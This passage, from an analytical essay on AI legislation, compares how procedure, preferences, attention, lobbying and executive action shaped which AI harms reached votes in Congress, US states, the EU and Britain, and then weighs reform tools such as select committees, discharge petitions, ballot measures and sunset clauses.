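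| Military use and chip exports | Laws on military AI in defence acts; negotiators dropped a chip rule in 2025, and new ones await a final defence bill | Federal subject | Outside the AI Act; Parliament could only pass a resolution on weapons | Hardly featured in AI bills |
| Energy costs of data centres | House leaders scheduled a floor vote in September 2026; the bill also needs the Senate | Laws in several states; Maine's governor vetoed a pause on building | AI developers must document energy use; no rule in the AI Act on household bills | Hardly featured in AI bills |
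| Catastrophic risk | Bills introduced; no committee vote on the main ones, and Senate talks stalled | Laws in California, New York and Illinois; California's governor vetoed a stricter bill | Law, 2024 | Ministers promised a law in 2024 but published no bill; a cyber bill with some testing powers is before Parliament |

Each column compares harms under one set of rules. Congress has the same committees, sixty-vote threshold and presidential veto for deepfakes as for hiring software, so those rules alone can't explain why it passed a law on deepfakes but not on hiring software. Each row compares one harm under different rules, but the politicians, companies and voters also differ. Cases where a rival explanation predicts a vote but none took place help show how much procedure matters.

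### Members' preferences

Preferences explain the top of the table well. Hardly anyone in the four systems defends sexual deepfakes of real people, and all four have banned them in some form. Preferences also explain a good deal about discrimination. The two parties in Congress disagree about whether unintentionally biased results should be illegal, although governors of both parties have resisted the broad version of such a ban.

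The stalled Senate talks on frontier models are harder to classify. The two sides disagreed about content, but their disagreement led to failure only because of the sixty-vote threshold. Under simple majority rule, John Thune and Ted Cruz could have tried to pass their own version with Republican votes.

State laws on companion chatbots show the same effect more clearly. Brennen found that Republican-backed bills were more likely than others to require strong age checks and parental supervision, but each party could enact its own version in the states it controlled. In the first half of 2026, companion chatbot laws or similar ones passed in eight states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, and in six where Democrats held all three. In Congress, the two parties have not agreed on one text on nearly the same subject. One-party control is still far from a guarantee of passage,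 since more than 100 chatbot bills produced those 14 laws.

Some stalled measures, such as the House Science Committee's ten AI bills and the DEFIANCE Act, had nearly unanimous support, so members' preferences are a poor explanation for why they stalled. Members might have found reasons to oppose them in a real debate, but most likely leaders wanted the time for other business.

Most of the contested bills fall between these cases. Nobody knows whether the FRONTIER Act or the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have won a majority, because no chamber has voted on either.

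### Attention and policy windows

A different explanation is that politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that a proposal moves when three things that usually develop separately come together: a problem people recognise, a solution specialists have already worked out, and a favourable political mood. He called this moment a policy window. It soon closes, so successful advocates tend to have a proposal ready.

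The EU's ban on nudification apps fits this account closely. The Grok scandal made the problem visible, and Spain and France soon had wording ready. But the policy window was partly procedural, because the AI Act happened to be open for amendment. Kingdon noted that some windows open on a schedule, as the one for the defence bill does every year.

Congress in September 2026 is harder to explain with Kingdon's framework. Legislators recognised the problem, and at least four sets of proposals existed. Kingdon could answer that the political conditions were missing, because the president and the Speaker opposed new rules. That is probably right, but it amounts to saying that people with vetoes opposed the proposals. His framework is also loose enough that someone can identify a missing condition after any failure.

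Daniel Schiff, who later helped build AGORA, applied the framework to AI in *Looking Through a Policy Window with Tinted Glasses* (2023), a study of federal strategy documents from the years before ChatGPT. He found that ethical and social concerns were on the agenda, but that economic growth and competition with other countries did more to shape the solutions officials proposed. The 147 documents that Congress enacted, with their many studies and few requirements, seem to continue that pattern.

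In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how a small circle of officials, committees and companies handles a subject for years at a time with little outside interest, while policy hardly changes. Then critics give the subject a new image and take it to other committees, agencies, courts or states, and policy changes fast. Their best-known example is nuclear power, which a friendly joint committee of Congress oversaw until opponents in the 1960s and 1970s shifted public discussion from progress to danger.

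Something similar seems to be happening with data centres. For about 15 years, Brennen writes, state laws on them did little except grant tax breaks. Then household electricity bills became the issue. In 2026 both Republican and Democratic states began to restrict data centres. Oklahoma made large customers cover the costs they cause, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Attention explains this change better than procedure does, because the states' rules for passing laws had not changed.

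In later work, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared stages of American government and found that the harder a stage is to complete, the more its output comes in long pauses and sudden jumps. Hearings follow the news fairly smoothly, but laws and budgets do not. On this view, rules and attention work together, because veto points hold back a response until pressure is high enough to get past all of them. There are less than ten years of useful data on AI, too little to test the idea. So far, the number of state AI laws has risen quickly but without one great jump. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) counts 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and Brennen separately counts 159 in 2025.

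Attention also follows events more closely than it follows expert judgments of danger. In a survey led by MIT researchers, 272 experts from 37 countries judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a one in ten chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. A list of 18 risks does little to help a legislature with time for one or two bills decide which to address.

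### Lobbying

OpenSecrets, which tracks political money in the United States, found that 158 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. Those 451 spent about $957 million on lobbying in 2023, but that total covers everything they lobbied on, because federal forms don't divide spending by subject. The specialised AI companies spent little at first. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, reported about $24 million for 2024.

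Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Money on this scale must buy access. Industry provides the largest group of witnesses in Congress, and Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's AI committee came from companies and three from civic groups. It is less clear whether money buys results. Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues through Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. On most issues the law stayed as it was,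 and its defenders had the advantage whatever their budget.

Veto points help to explain that advantage. Lobbyists who want a law have to persuade the chair, the floor leaders, sixty senators and the president, but they need only one of them to block it. Nvidia and the White House got the chip rule out of the 2025 defence bill after a Senate majority had voted for it. The same effort would have achieved less in a system with fewer veto points.

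But heavy lobbying doesn't always stop a law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €113 million in 2023, the year negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Companies obtained changes to the act and later a delay, but the act still became law. Lobbying seems to explain the details of AI laws, particularly the narrowing of discrimination laws, better than it explains which harms get onto the agenda.

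### Executive action instead of a vote

Legislators may also leave a harm alone because the executive is already dealing with it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the FRONTIER Act later used. He relied on a 1950 law on defence production, so he needed no vote. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Brennen writes that by July 2026 the Trump administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

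The Commerce Department introduced its main export controls on AI chips in October 2022 under powers it already had. Congress now has chip bills partly because members want to limit the president's freedom to relax those controls. In this case, executive action put the subject on the legislative agenda instead of substituting for legislation.

For discrimination, the substitute for new legislation was enforcement of older civil rights law, and that enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a practice harms a protected group without any proof of intent, which include most cases of biased software. The Algorithmic Accountability Act was still in committee at the end of 2025, although pressure for a federal law should have grown if executive action and legislation were simple substitutes.

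Since late 2023 a British government body, now called the AI Security Institute, has tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. Ministers can point to this testing as a substitute for legislation whenever someone asks for a bill, although by October 2026 they were telling MPs that they could not rely on the companies alone.

Executive action can also influence what legislatures take up. Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws exempted child safety and data centres, and both became busy areas of state lawmaking in 2026. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, down from 39 by the same date in 2025, but the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109.

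Brennen is cautious about the cause. The order threatened states' broadband money, and states without new AI laws had more of it at stake on average ($921 million) than states with them ($742 million). But California alone could reverse this pattern. If it passes an AI law, as Brennen expected, the average becomes $780 million for states without new laws and $874 million for states with them.

### Why the EU passed a general AI law and the UK did not

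The EU has had a general AI law since 2024 and Britain still has none, the opposite of what you would expect from the number of vetoes in each system. A bill backed by a British government with a Commons majority faces far fewer vetoes than a proposed EU law does.

Tsebelis would object to that use of his theory. He argues that large policy changes are unlikely when there are many veto players with distant positions, and possible but not certain when there are few. His 1999 study of labour laws in Western Europe found that governments with several distant partners passed few important laws, while governments with few partners varied widely in how many they passed. Britain's lack of an AI law is consistent with the theory, but only because the theory predicts little about countries like Britain, which have few veto players.

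Control over proposals explains more about which AI harms reach a vote than veto points do. If British ministers prefer the existing law, they propose nothing, and neither a committee of MPs nor the Lords can make them. The European Commission wanted an AI law, and once it had proposed one, France, Germany and Italy could not block it by themselves.

The EU's record supports this. The same institutions considered the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive in overlapping years, but the Commission stood by the first and withdrew the second. Governments' lack of interest in the directive is a rival explanation, but that lack of interest would have mattered less if the Commission had pressed on.

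This explanation comes close to saying that the Commission wanted a law and British ministers did not, which is a claim about preferences. Procedure explains whose preferences count, but not why the two proposers wanted different things. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that the Commission prefers to govern through regulation because it has a small budget and companies bear the cost of complying. The Commission also had to keep a market of 27 countries uniform, and national laws could divide it. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Britain had left that market, and its ministers hoped to attract AI companies with lighter rules.

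Timing matters too. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when few voters had heard of the subject and the United States was not pressing Europe to hold back. Labour made its promise in 2024 and then had to consider a hostile American administration. If the Commission had started in 2025, it might well have proposed much less.

Counting only general AI laws also makes Britain look less active than it is, since it has legislated quickly on deepfakes and abuse images. Control over proposals lets a government start a bill, but it still needs the votes to pass it. Canada's minority government controlled most of the timetable and still lost its AI bill.

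### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Democrats will take over every committee in Congress in January 2027, but the handover will be a poor test of how much procedure matters, because the election has changed the members as well as the chairs. If the House passes a bill on AI testing in the spring, either the new chairs or the new members could explain it.

A better test needs control of the agenda to change while the members stay the same. In 2001 Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave Democrats control of an evenly divided Senate without changing its members. Chris Den Hartog and Nathan Monroe compared energy companies' share prices around the announcement and found that oil and gas companies, which Republicans tended to favour, lost ground to renewable energy companies. Investors evidently thought control of the schedule was worth money on its own. A party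 switch or a few deaths in a closely divided chamber could produce the same situation for AI companies.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act provides a weaker version of this test, since it stalled in the same two committees under chairs from both parties. But a friendly chair may have ranked other bills higher.

Rule changes can also help test how much procedure matters, as Colorado's requirement that committees vote on every bill did for the cartel theory. California's suspense file may allow a cleaner test because it has a $50,000 cost threshold. If the file itself kills bills, their survival rate should drop sharply at the threshold. Researchers would have to check whether sponsors trim their bills to stay just below it.

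Researchers could test the effect of committee powers using only AI bills, because some states' bills share language. Carvão and colleagues describe a project by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University that traces how language spreads through 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from 2023 to April 2025. Researchers could combine it with Anzia and Jackman's record of committee powers to see whether nearly identical bills reach the floor more often where committees can't let a bill die. Political differences between the states could still affect the result.

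Lotteries come closest to an experiment on agenda control. Canada's House of Commons draws lots to decide the order in which ordinary members may bring their bills forward. A 2014 study of the draw by Peter Loewen and colleagues found that governing-party members who won the right to propose gained votes at the next election. The British ballot for private members' bills is also random. Neither lottery has yet given enough AI bills a high place to compare them with those that drew a low one, but the comparison gets easier with each session in which MPs introduce more.

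## What reformers can change

Elections change who schedules and blocks bills. Reformers can also try to change the route bills take. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that after the 2026 midterms, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly in the next Congress, and that several wanted a new committee.

### A committee for AI

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called in September for a select committee, a panel that a chamber sets up for one subject. He thought Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a select committee with subpoena power, leaders from both parties and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan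 Senate Select Committee*. John Hickenlooper proposed a similar panel in his November letter to the two candidates for majority leader.

One of those candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered by proposing a joint committee of both chambers to develop bipartisan bills. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that Van Hollen also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995.

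These proposals are vague about whether the new panel could send its own bills to the floor. Gallego's panel would make recommendations that existing committees could ignore, and Hickenlooper's letter says only that the panel could "complement" existing committees. Some earlier panels could send bills to the floor and others could not, with mixed results.

| Panel | Could it send bills to the floor? | What happened |
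|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | Yes, in both chambers | It dominated nuclear policy for decades; Congress abolished it after critics said it was too close to the industry |
| House Homeland Security Committee, temporary from 2003 and permanent since 2005 | Yes | Older committees kept immigration and much of disaster relief |
| House global warming committee, 2007–11 | No | It held dozens of hearings; Republicans closed it when they won the House |
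| House select committee on China, since 2023 | No | Its leaders wrote the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban |

The TikTok law shows that a panel without the power to report bills can still get a law passed if key lawmakers support it. The China committee's leaders introduced their bill on 5 March 2024. Energy and Commerce approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and the House passed it the following week. The global warming committee started with opposition from John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce in 2007 and said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The global warming committee's chairman, Ed Markey, helped write a major climate bill, but he did so as a member of Energy and Commerce, and the Senate never voted on it.

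Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee on AI modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). If it had the same powers, one group of members could write an AI bill and take it to both floors, which would remove most of the rivalry between committees over jurisdiction. But the AI industry would then have only one committee to win over. The atomic energy committee lasted for decades and helped to promote the technology it oversaw.

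A new committee would also take power from the existing ones. Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of Senate Commerce, has six principles for AI law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). A panel that could write its own bills would take over much of that work just as she became chair. The House can create a committee by majority vote when it adopts its rules in January. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a resolution to create one, so Democrats would probably need Republican votes.

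Chuck Schumer defeated Van Hollen in a secret ballot for Democratic leader on 1 December (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Van Hollen got 12 votes (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). The result makes a joint committee less likely. During the contest, Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests that the existing committees will write the bills.

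Schumer has worked around the committees before. In 2023 he and three other senators, the Senate AI Working Group, held nine forums on AI. At the first, he asked almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and all of them raised a hand, according to Fortune (2024). The group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* described its aim as complementing the committees' work, and the senators then handed their recommendations to those committees. The Rules Committee approved bills on AI in elections the same day, but none became law.

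Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call Schumer's decision to do so much of this work in private a consequential mistake. They have a point about public trust, but even with open meetings, the bills would have faced the same committee chairs and the same crowded floor schedule.

Investigations don't need a new committee. Democrats gain subpoena power when Congress convenes on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has already promised an inquiry into Nvidia. Newsweek describes the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus as the first to focus on the risks of advanced AI. The caucus has no formal powers, but it may be useful for collecting signatures.

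### Forcing a vote in the House

A discharge petition can bring a bill to the House floor without the support of the committee chair or the Speaker. Few succeed, but small majorities have made them easier because only a handful of majority-party members need to sign. The petition on the Epstein files needed four Republicans along with every Democrat.

One recent discharge petition led to a law. In September 2024, Democrat Abigail Spanberger and Republican Garret Graves got 218 signatures for a bill to raise the pensions of some former public employees. The House passed it 327 to 75, the Senate followed, and Joe Biden signed it in January 2025. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $196 billion over ten years, and no committee had reworked the text to reduce that cost.

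In December 2025 four Republicans joined Democrats on another petition, which forced a House vote on extending health insurance subsidies for three years. The House passed the extension 230 to 196 in January 2026, but the Senate had already rejected the same policy, which got 51 of the 60 votes it needed. An AI testing bill brought to the House floor by petition would also need 60 votes in the Senate.

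Signing a discharge petition can hurt members politically because their names are public. Thomas Massie of Kentucky launched the Epstein petition and Marjorie Taylor Greene signed it. Trump backed a primary challenger to Massie and broke with Greene. Greene has resigned and Massie is leaving Congress, though both had quarrelled with Trump over other matters. Massie is also pessimistic about AI laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, referring to technology companies' political money.

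Leaders can also delay a petition. The last signature on the Epstein petition came from Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had won a special election. Speaker Johnson waited seven weeks to swear her in, saying the House was not in session.

The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, looked like a good subject for a discharge petition in this Congress. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, and a June tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed Senate passage as its latest step. Both parties support the bill, so 218 signatures in the House seem within reach. But members of the majority seldom defy their own Speaker by signing a petition for a bill they expect leaders to schedule eventually.

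Since 2019 the House has had a gentler procedure, the Consensus Calendar, for bills with at least 290 cosponsors. The Speaker must choose one bill from it in most weeks of the session. A bill leaves the calendar once its main committee reports it, so the procedure cannot help bills stuck at the next stage, such as those the Science Committee approved in June.

### Votes that a law schedules in advance

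Congress sometimes commits itself to a vote before it knows what it will be voting on. The best-known case is the closure of military bases. Members agreed that the country had too many bases, but each defended the ones at home. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list, which the president could accept or send back only as a whole. The closures then took effect unless both chambers passed a resolution against them within a set period. In 2005 the House rejected such a resolution by 324 votes to 85.

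The base-closure procedure changes the default by letting a commission's proposal take effect unless Congress votes it down. Suppose the law is at 10 on the strictness scale, the median member at 50 and the president at 15, and a commission sets an AI rule at 50. The president would veto this rule if it were an ordinary bill. Under the base-closure procedure it would stand, because the median member has no reason to vote it down. This works only if the president cannot reject the rule first, a power he had with the bases. But the law creating the commission needs the president's signature, and a president who would veto the rule has the same reason to veto that law.

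Members also learned from the base closures, and through the 2010s Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for another round. *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a 20-member AI commission that a group including Lieu proposed that year. The commission's reports would not have forced a vote on anything, and Congress never voted on creating the commission.

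Under "fast track" laws, Congress promised to vote yes or no on trade agreements within a fixed time, with no amendments and no filibuster, which gave the president much of an agenda setter's power. But each chamber can rewrite its own rules. In 2008 President Bush sent Congress an agreement with Colombia against the wishes of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline. Congress approved the agreement three years later.

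The most heavily used fast procedure is for repealing rules. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the Senate overturn a recent agency rule by simple majority, and the agency can't issue substantially the same rule again without a new law. In 2018 Congress used it to overturn guidance that warned lenders about racial discrimination in car loans, with a Senate vote of 51 to 47. Congress has no comparable shortcut for adopting such guidance as law, so 51 senators could overturn a rule on biased lending software, while writing that rule into statute would take 60.

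### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces the subject back onto the agenda but doesn't guarantee renewal. Congress extended the preclearance rules of the Voting Rights Act four times, the last time by 98 to 0 in the Senate. But when the Senate voted 52 to 47 in March 2004 to extend the 1994 ban on assault weapons, it did so by amending a bill that would have shielded gun makers from lawsuits. The amended bill then lost 90 to 8, and the ban expired that September without a House vote.

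In the model, an expiry date on an AI law can help those who want weaker rules. Suppose a president at 70 signs a law at 50, and a president at 15 then takes office. Without an expiry date, the law stays at 50 because that is inside the gridlock interval. With an expiry date, the default returns to 10. A proposer who wants strict rules can now get at most 40 if Congress will override a veto, and at most 20 if it won't. A floor leader at 5 can let the law lapse by not holding a vote.

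Supporters of strict rules should therefore want only the preemption to expire, while companies should want only the duties to expire. The June draft of the Great American AI Act was roughly a compromise between these positions.

A review clause is weaker because the law continues whatever the reviewer does. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole act every four years from 2029, in addition to yearly reviews of the uses it bans or classes as high-risk. The Commission missed the first yearly deadline, with no effect on the law. Still, a review gives campaigners a date and an official obligation to cite, as members of the European Parliament did when they asked for a ban on nudification apps.

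### Drafting choices

Instead of changing the procedure, sponsors can word a bill to help steer it to a friendly committee, though mentioning AI in the title isn't enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the House Judiciary subcommittee with AI in its name covers courts, copyright, patents and trademarks. A bill that treats AI imitation of a singer's voice as a property issue would probably go to Judiciary, while one that treats it as consumer fraud would probably go to Energy and Commerce.

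Splitting a subject into separate bills helps the more popular part advance. The DEFIANCE Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, has passed the Senate twice. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act covers fake media of federal candidates, and in June 2026 Steptoe's tracker still listed it as introduced. A single bill covering both would have exposed the provisions on sexual deepfakes to the free-speech objections raised against the election bill.

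When the popular part of a bill passes separately, the less popular part has to pass without it. If sponsors put AI bias tests for employers in one bill with chatbot rules for children, some members would vote for both to get the chatbot rules. Once the chatbot rules pass on their own, those members lose that reason to support the bias tests. But each measure added to a bill also brings its own opponents. Van Hollen's list of AI measures included a competition bill aimed at the largest online platforms, and bundling it with the others would add those platforms' lobbyists to the opposition.

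Democrats have not settled on an approach. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (June 2026) described some as working on compromises and others as wanting sweeping regulation. Attaching a rider to a must-pass bill avoids part of this choice because members vote on the whole bill, but negotiators can also drop the rider without a vote.

### Ballot measures

About half of American states let citizens put a proposed law to voters, which bypasses committees, both chambers and the governor. In California a measure needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the 2026 ballot. Collecting that many is expensive, but sponsors may not have to finish the campaign. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected enough signatures for a privacy measure and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law instead. The legislature passed one unanimously on the last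 day for withdrawal. Companies that disliked the bill accepted it because a legislature can amend its own law far more easily than one that voters have passed.

Mactaggart thought later amendments might weaken the law, so he went back to voters in 2020 with Proposition 24. It passed with 56% of the vote and created a privacy agency with power to write rules on automated decisions. In 2025 the agency adopted rules requiring businesses that let software make important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to tell people and usually let them opt out. Companies have until January 2027 to comply. California's legislature has repeatedly failed to pass a general law on such software. The agency's rules don't protect people from biased results, and the agency narrowed them after business groups and Governor Newsom objected.

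Ballot measures on AI have begun to work as bargaining tools. In late 2025, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, filed rival California measures on chatbots and children. In January 2026 they agreed on a joint text. OpenAI, which could have spent heavily against the stricter measure, got a say in the wording, and no elected legislator took part in the negotiation.

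Ballot initiatives are also open to anyone with enough money. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on California's Proposition 22, which let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. Voters approved it, and the legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority.

### Requests and amendments in Europe

Members of the European Parliament can formally request a law under Article 225 when the Commission won't propose one, but they can't bypass it with a ballot measure. Under a 2010 agreement, the Commission should reply within three months and, if it accepts, propose a law within a year or put it in its next work programme. The 2020 request for liability rules took nearly two years to produce a proposal, which the Commission later withdrew. The nudification ban took less than a year because a suitable bill was already open to amendment. Members who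 want a quick result would do better to watch for the next amendment to the AI Act than to draft a request, although a request can put the subject in the Commission's plans.

Amendments in the House of Lords need a suitable bill too, and their effect depends on what ministers are willing to concede. The government already supported a deepfake offence in principle, and peers got it to change the offence's test of intent. On copyright, peers won several votes and obtained two reports. They can reliably make ministers explain a position in public, but they may achieve nothing more on subjects without strong public support.

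### Powers that regulators already hold

Legislators can vote once to give an agency a broad power, which the agency can then use against harms that nobody had in mind at the time. The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices dates from 1938. In December 2023, although Congress had passed no law on biased facial recognition, the commission used that power to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian areas.

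How an agency uses a broad power depends on who runs it. The commission's proposed policy statement of July 2026, which could penalise companies for trying to avoid discriminatory outputs, relies on the same statute as the Rite Aid case. Courts have also become less willing to accept broad readings of statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, so an agency that applies a 1938 statute to frontier models would face a hard legal fight.

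The EU gives the Commission a more closely defined power to add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list. A new use must fall within the subjects already on the list and be at least as dangerous as the uses there. An addition takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs 361 votes to object, so absences help the Commission. The power lasts for five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council refuses. The Commission can't use it to add bans, so the nudification ban needed a full law.

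Delegating to an agency suits subjects that change quickly, such as the computing threshold for a frontier model. It suits discrimination less well, because the main dispute there is whether an unintended disparity should be illegal at all. Legislators who delegate that question avoid deciding it themselves, and the next administration can answer it differently.

### The case for keeping vetoes

Most of these tools weaken someone's power to block legislation, but that power can be useful. James Madison thought American governments made too many laws too easily, and he defended the Senate in *The Federalist* partly as a cure. Vetoes also give people time to find mistakes, which are easy to make in AI policy because a rule that relies on a computing threshold or a particular test may be out of date within a year or two.

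Veto points stop contested laws, but hasty laws are often popular and can still pass. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made websites liable for promoting sex trafficking. The House approved it 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, although critics warned that it would push sex workers into more dangerous settings. Nobody who controlled a veto point wanted to slow the bill down. Congress's auditors found that by March 2021 prosecutors had used its new criminal offence once. The removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act also passed with little opposition, though its effects are not yet clear.

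Defenders also say that vetoes protect minorities. The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in *The Logic of Democracy* (2006) that simple majority rule does this better. Majorities shift, so a group that loses one vote can join the winning side later, while a supermajority rule protects only the minority that prefers existing law. The Senate's record on race supports him. For decades southern senators used the filibuster to protect segregation, and in 1964 they held up the Civil Rights Act for about two months. People harmed by biased hiring software want the law to change, so vetoes mostly work against them. Vetoes would help them if a law already protected them and a new majority wanted to repeal it.

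The argument most relevant to AI is that vetoes make promises credible. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the general case in a 1989 article about England after the revolution of 1688. Once Parliament could stop the Crown from changing the terms of its debts, lenders trusted the government more, and its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Later historians noted that interest rates stayed high for decades, so vetoes were probably only part of the reason. A company deciding whether to build a testing department has a similar need to trust that the rules will last. Biden's order on reporting safety tests lasted fifteen months because one person could revoke it. A statute with the same content would probably still be in force.

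Rules that make a law easier to pass also make it easier to repeal. Suppose an AI law stands at 50, and an election then moves the median senator to 20 and the president to 15, with a floor leader at 5. If a simple majority is enough, the leader can move the law to 5. If the Senate still needs 60 votes, and the senator who would cast the sixtieth vote for a looser law is at 40, that senator will reject anything below 30, so most of the law survives.

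Preemption works the same way. In November 2025 opponents of a moratorium on state AI laws asked the four leaders of Congress to keep it out of the defence bill, in a letter that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published. The first attempt to pass the moratorium, that summer, needed only a simple majority, so it failed for lack of support rather than because of the filibuster. In the autumn the sixty-vote threshold did help the states.

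Republicans will be in the minority in next year's House and could use the same tools. A few Democrats who want one national standard could join them in a discharge petition for a preemption bill, though the 30-day wait means they could not force a vote before the spring.

Senate Democrats may also hear calls to abolish the filibuster. If they abolished it in 2027, an AI bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so they would gain little on AI before he leaves office in January 2029. The next majority that wanted to cancel state AI laws would then need only 51 Senate votes, or 50 and the vice president's.
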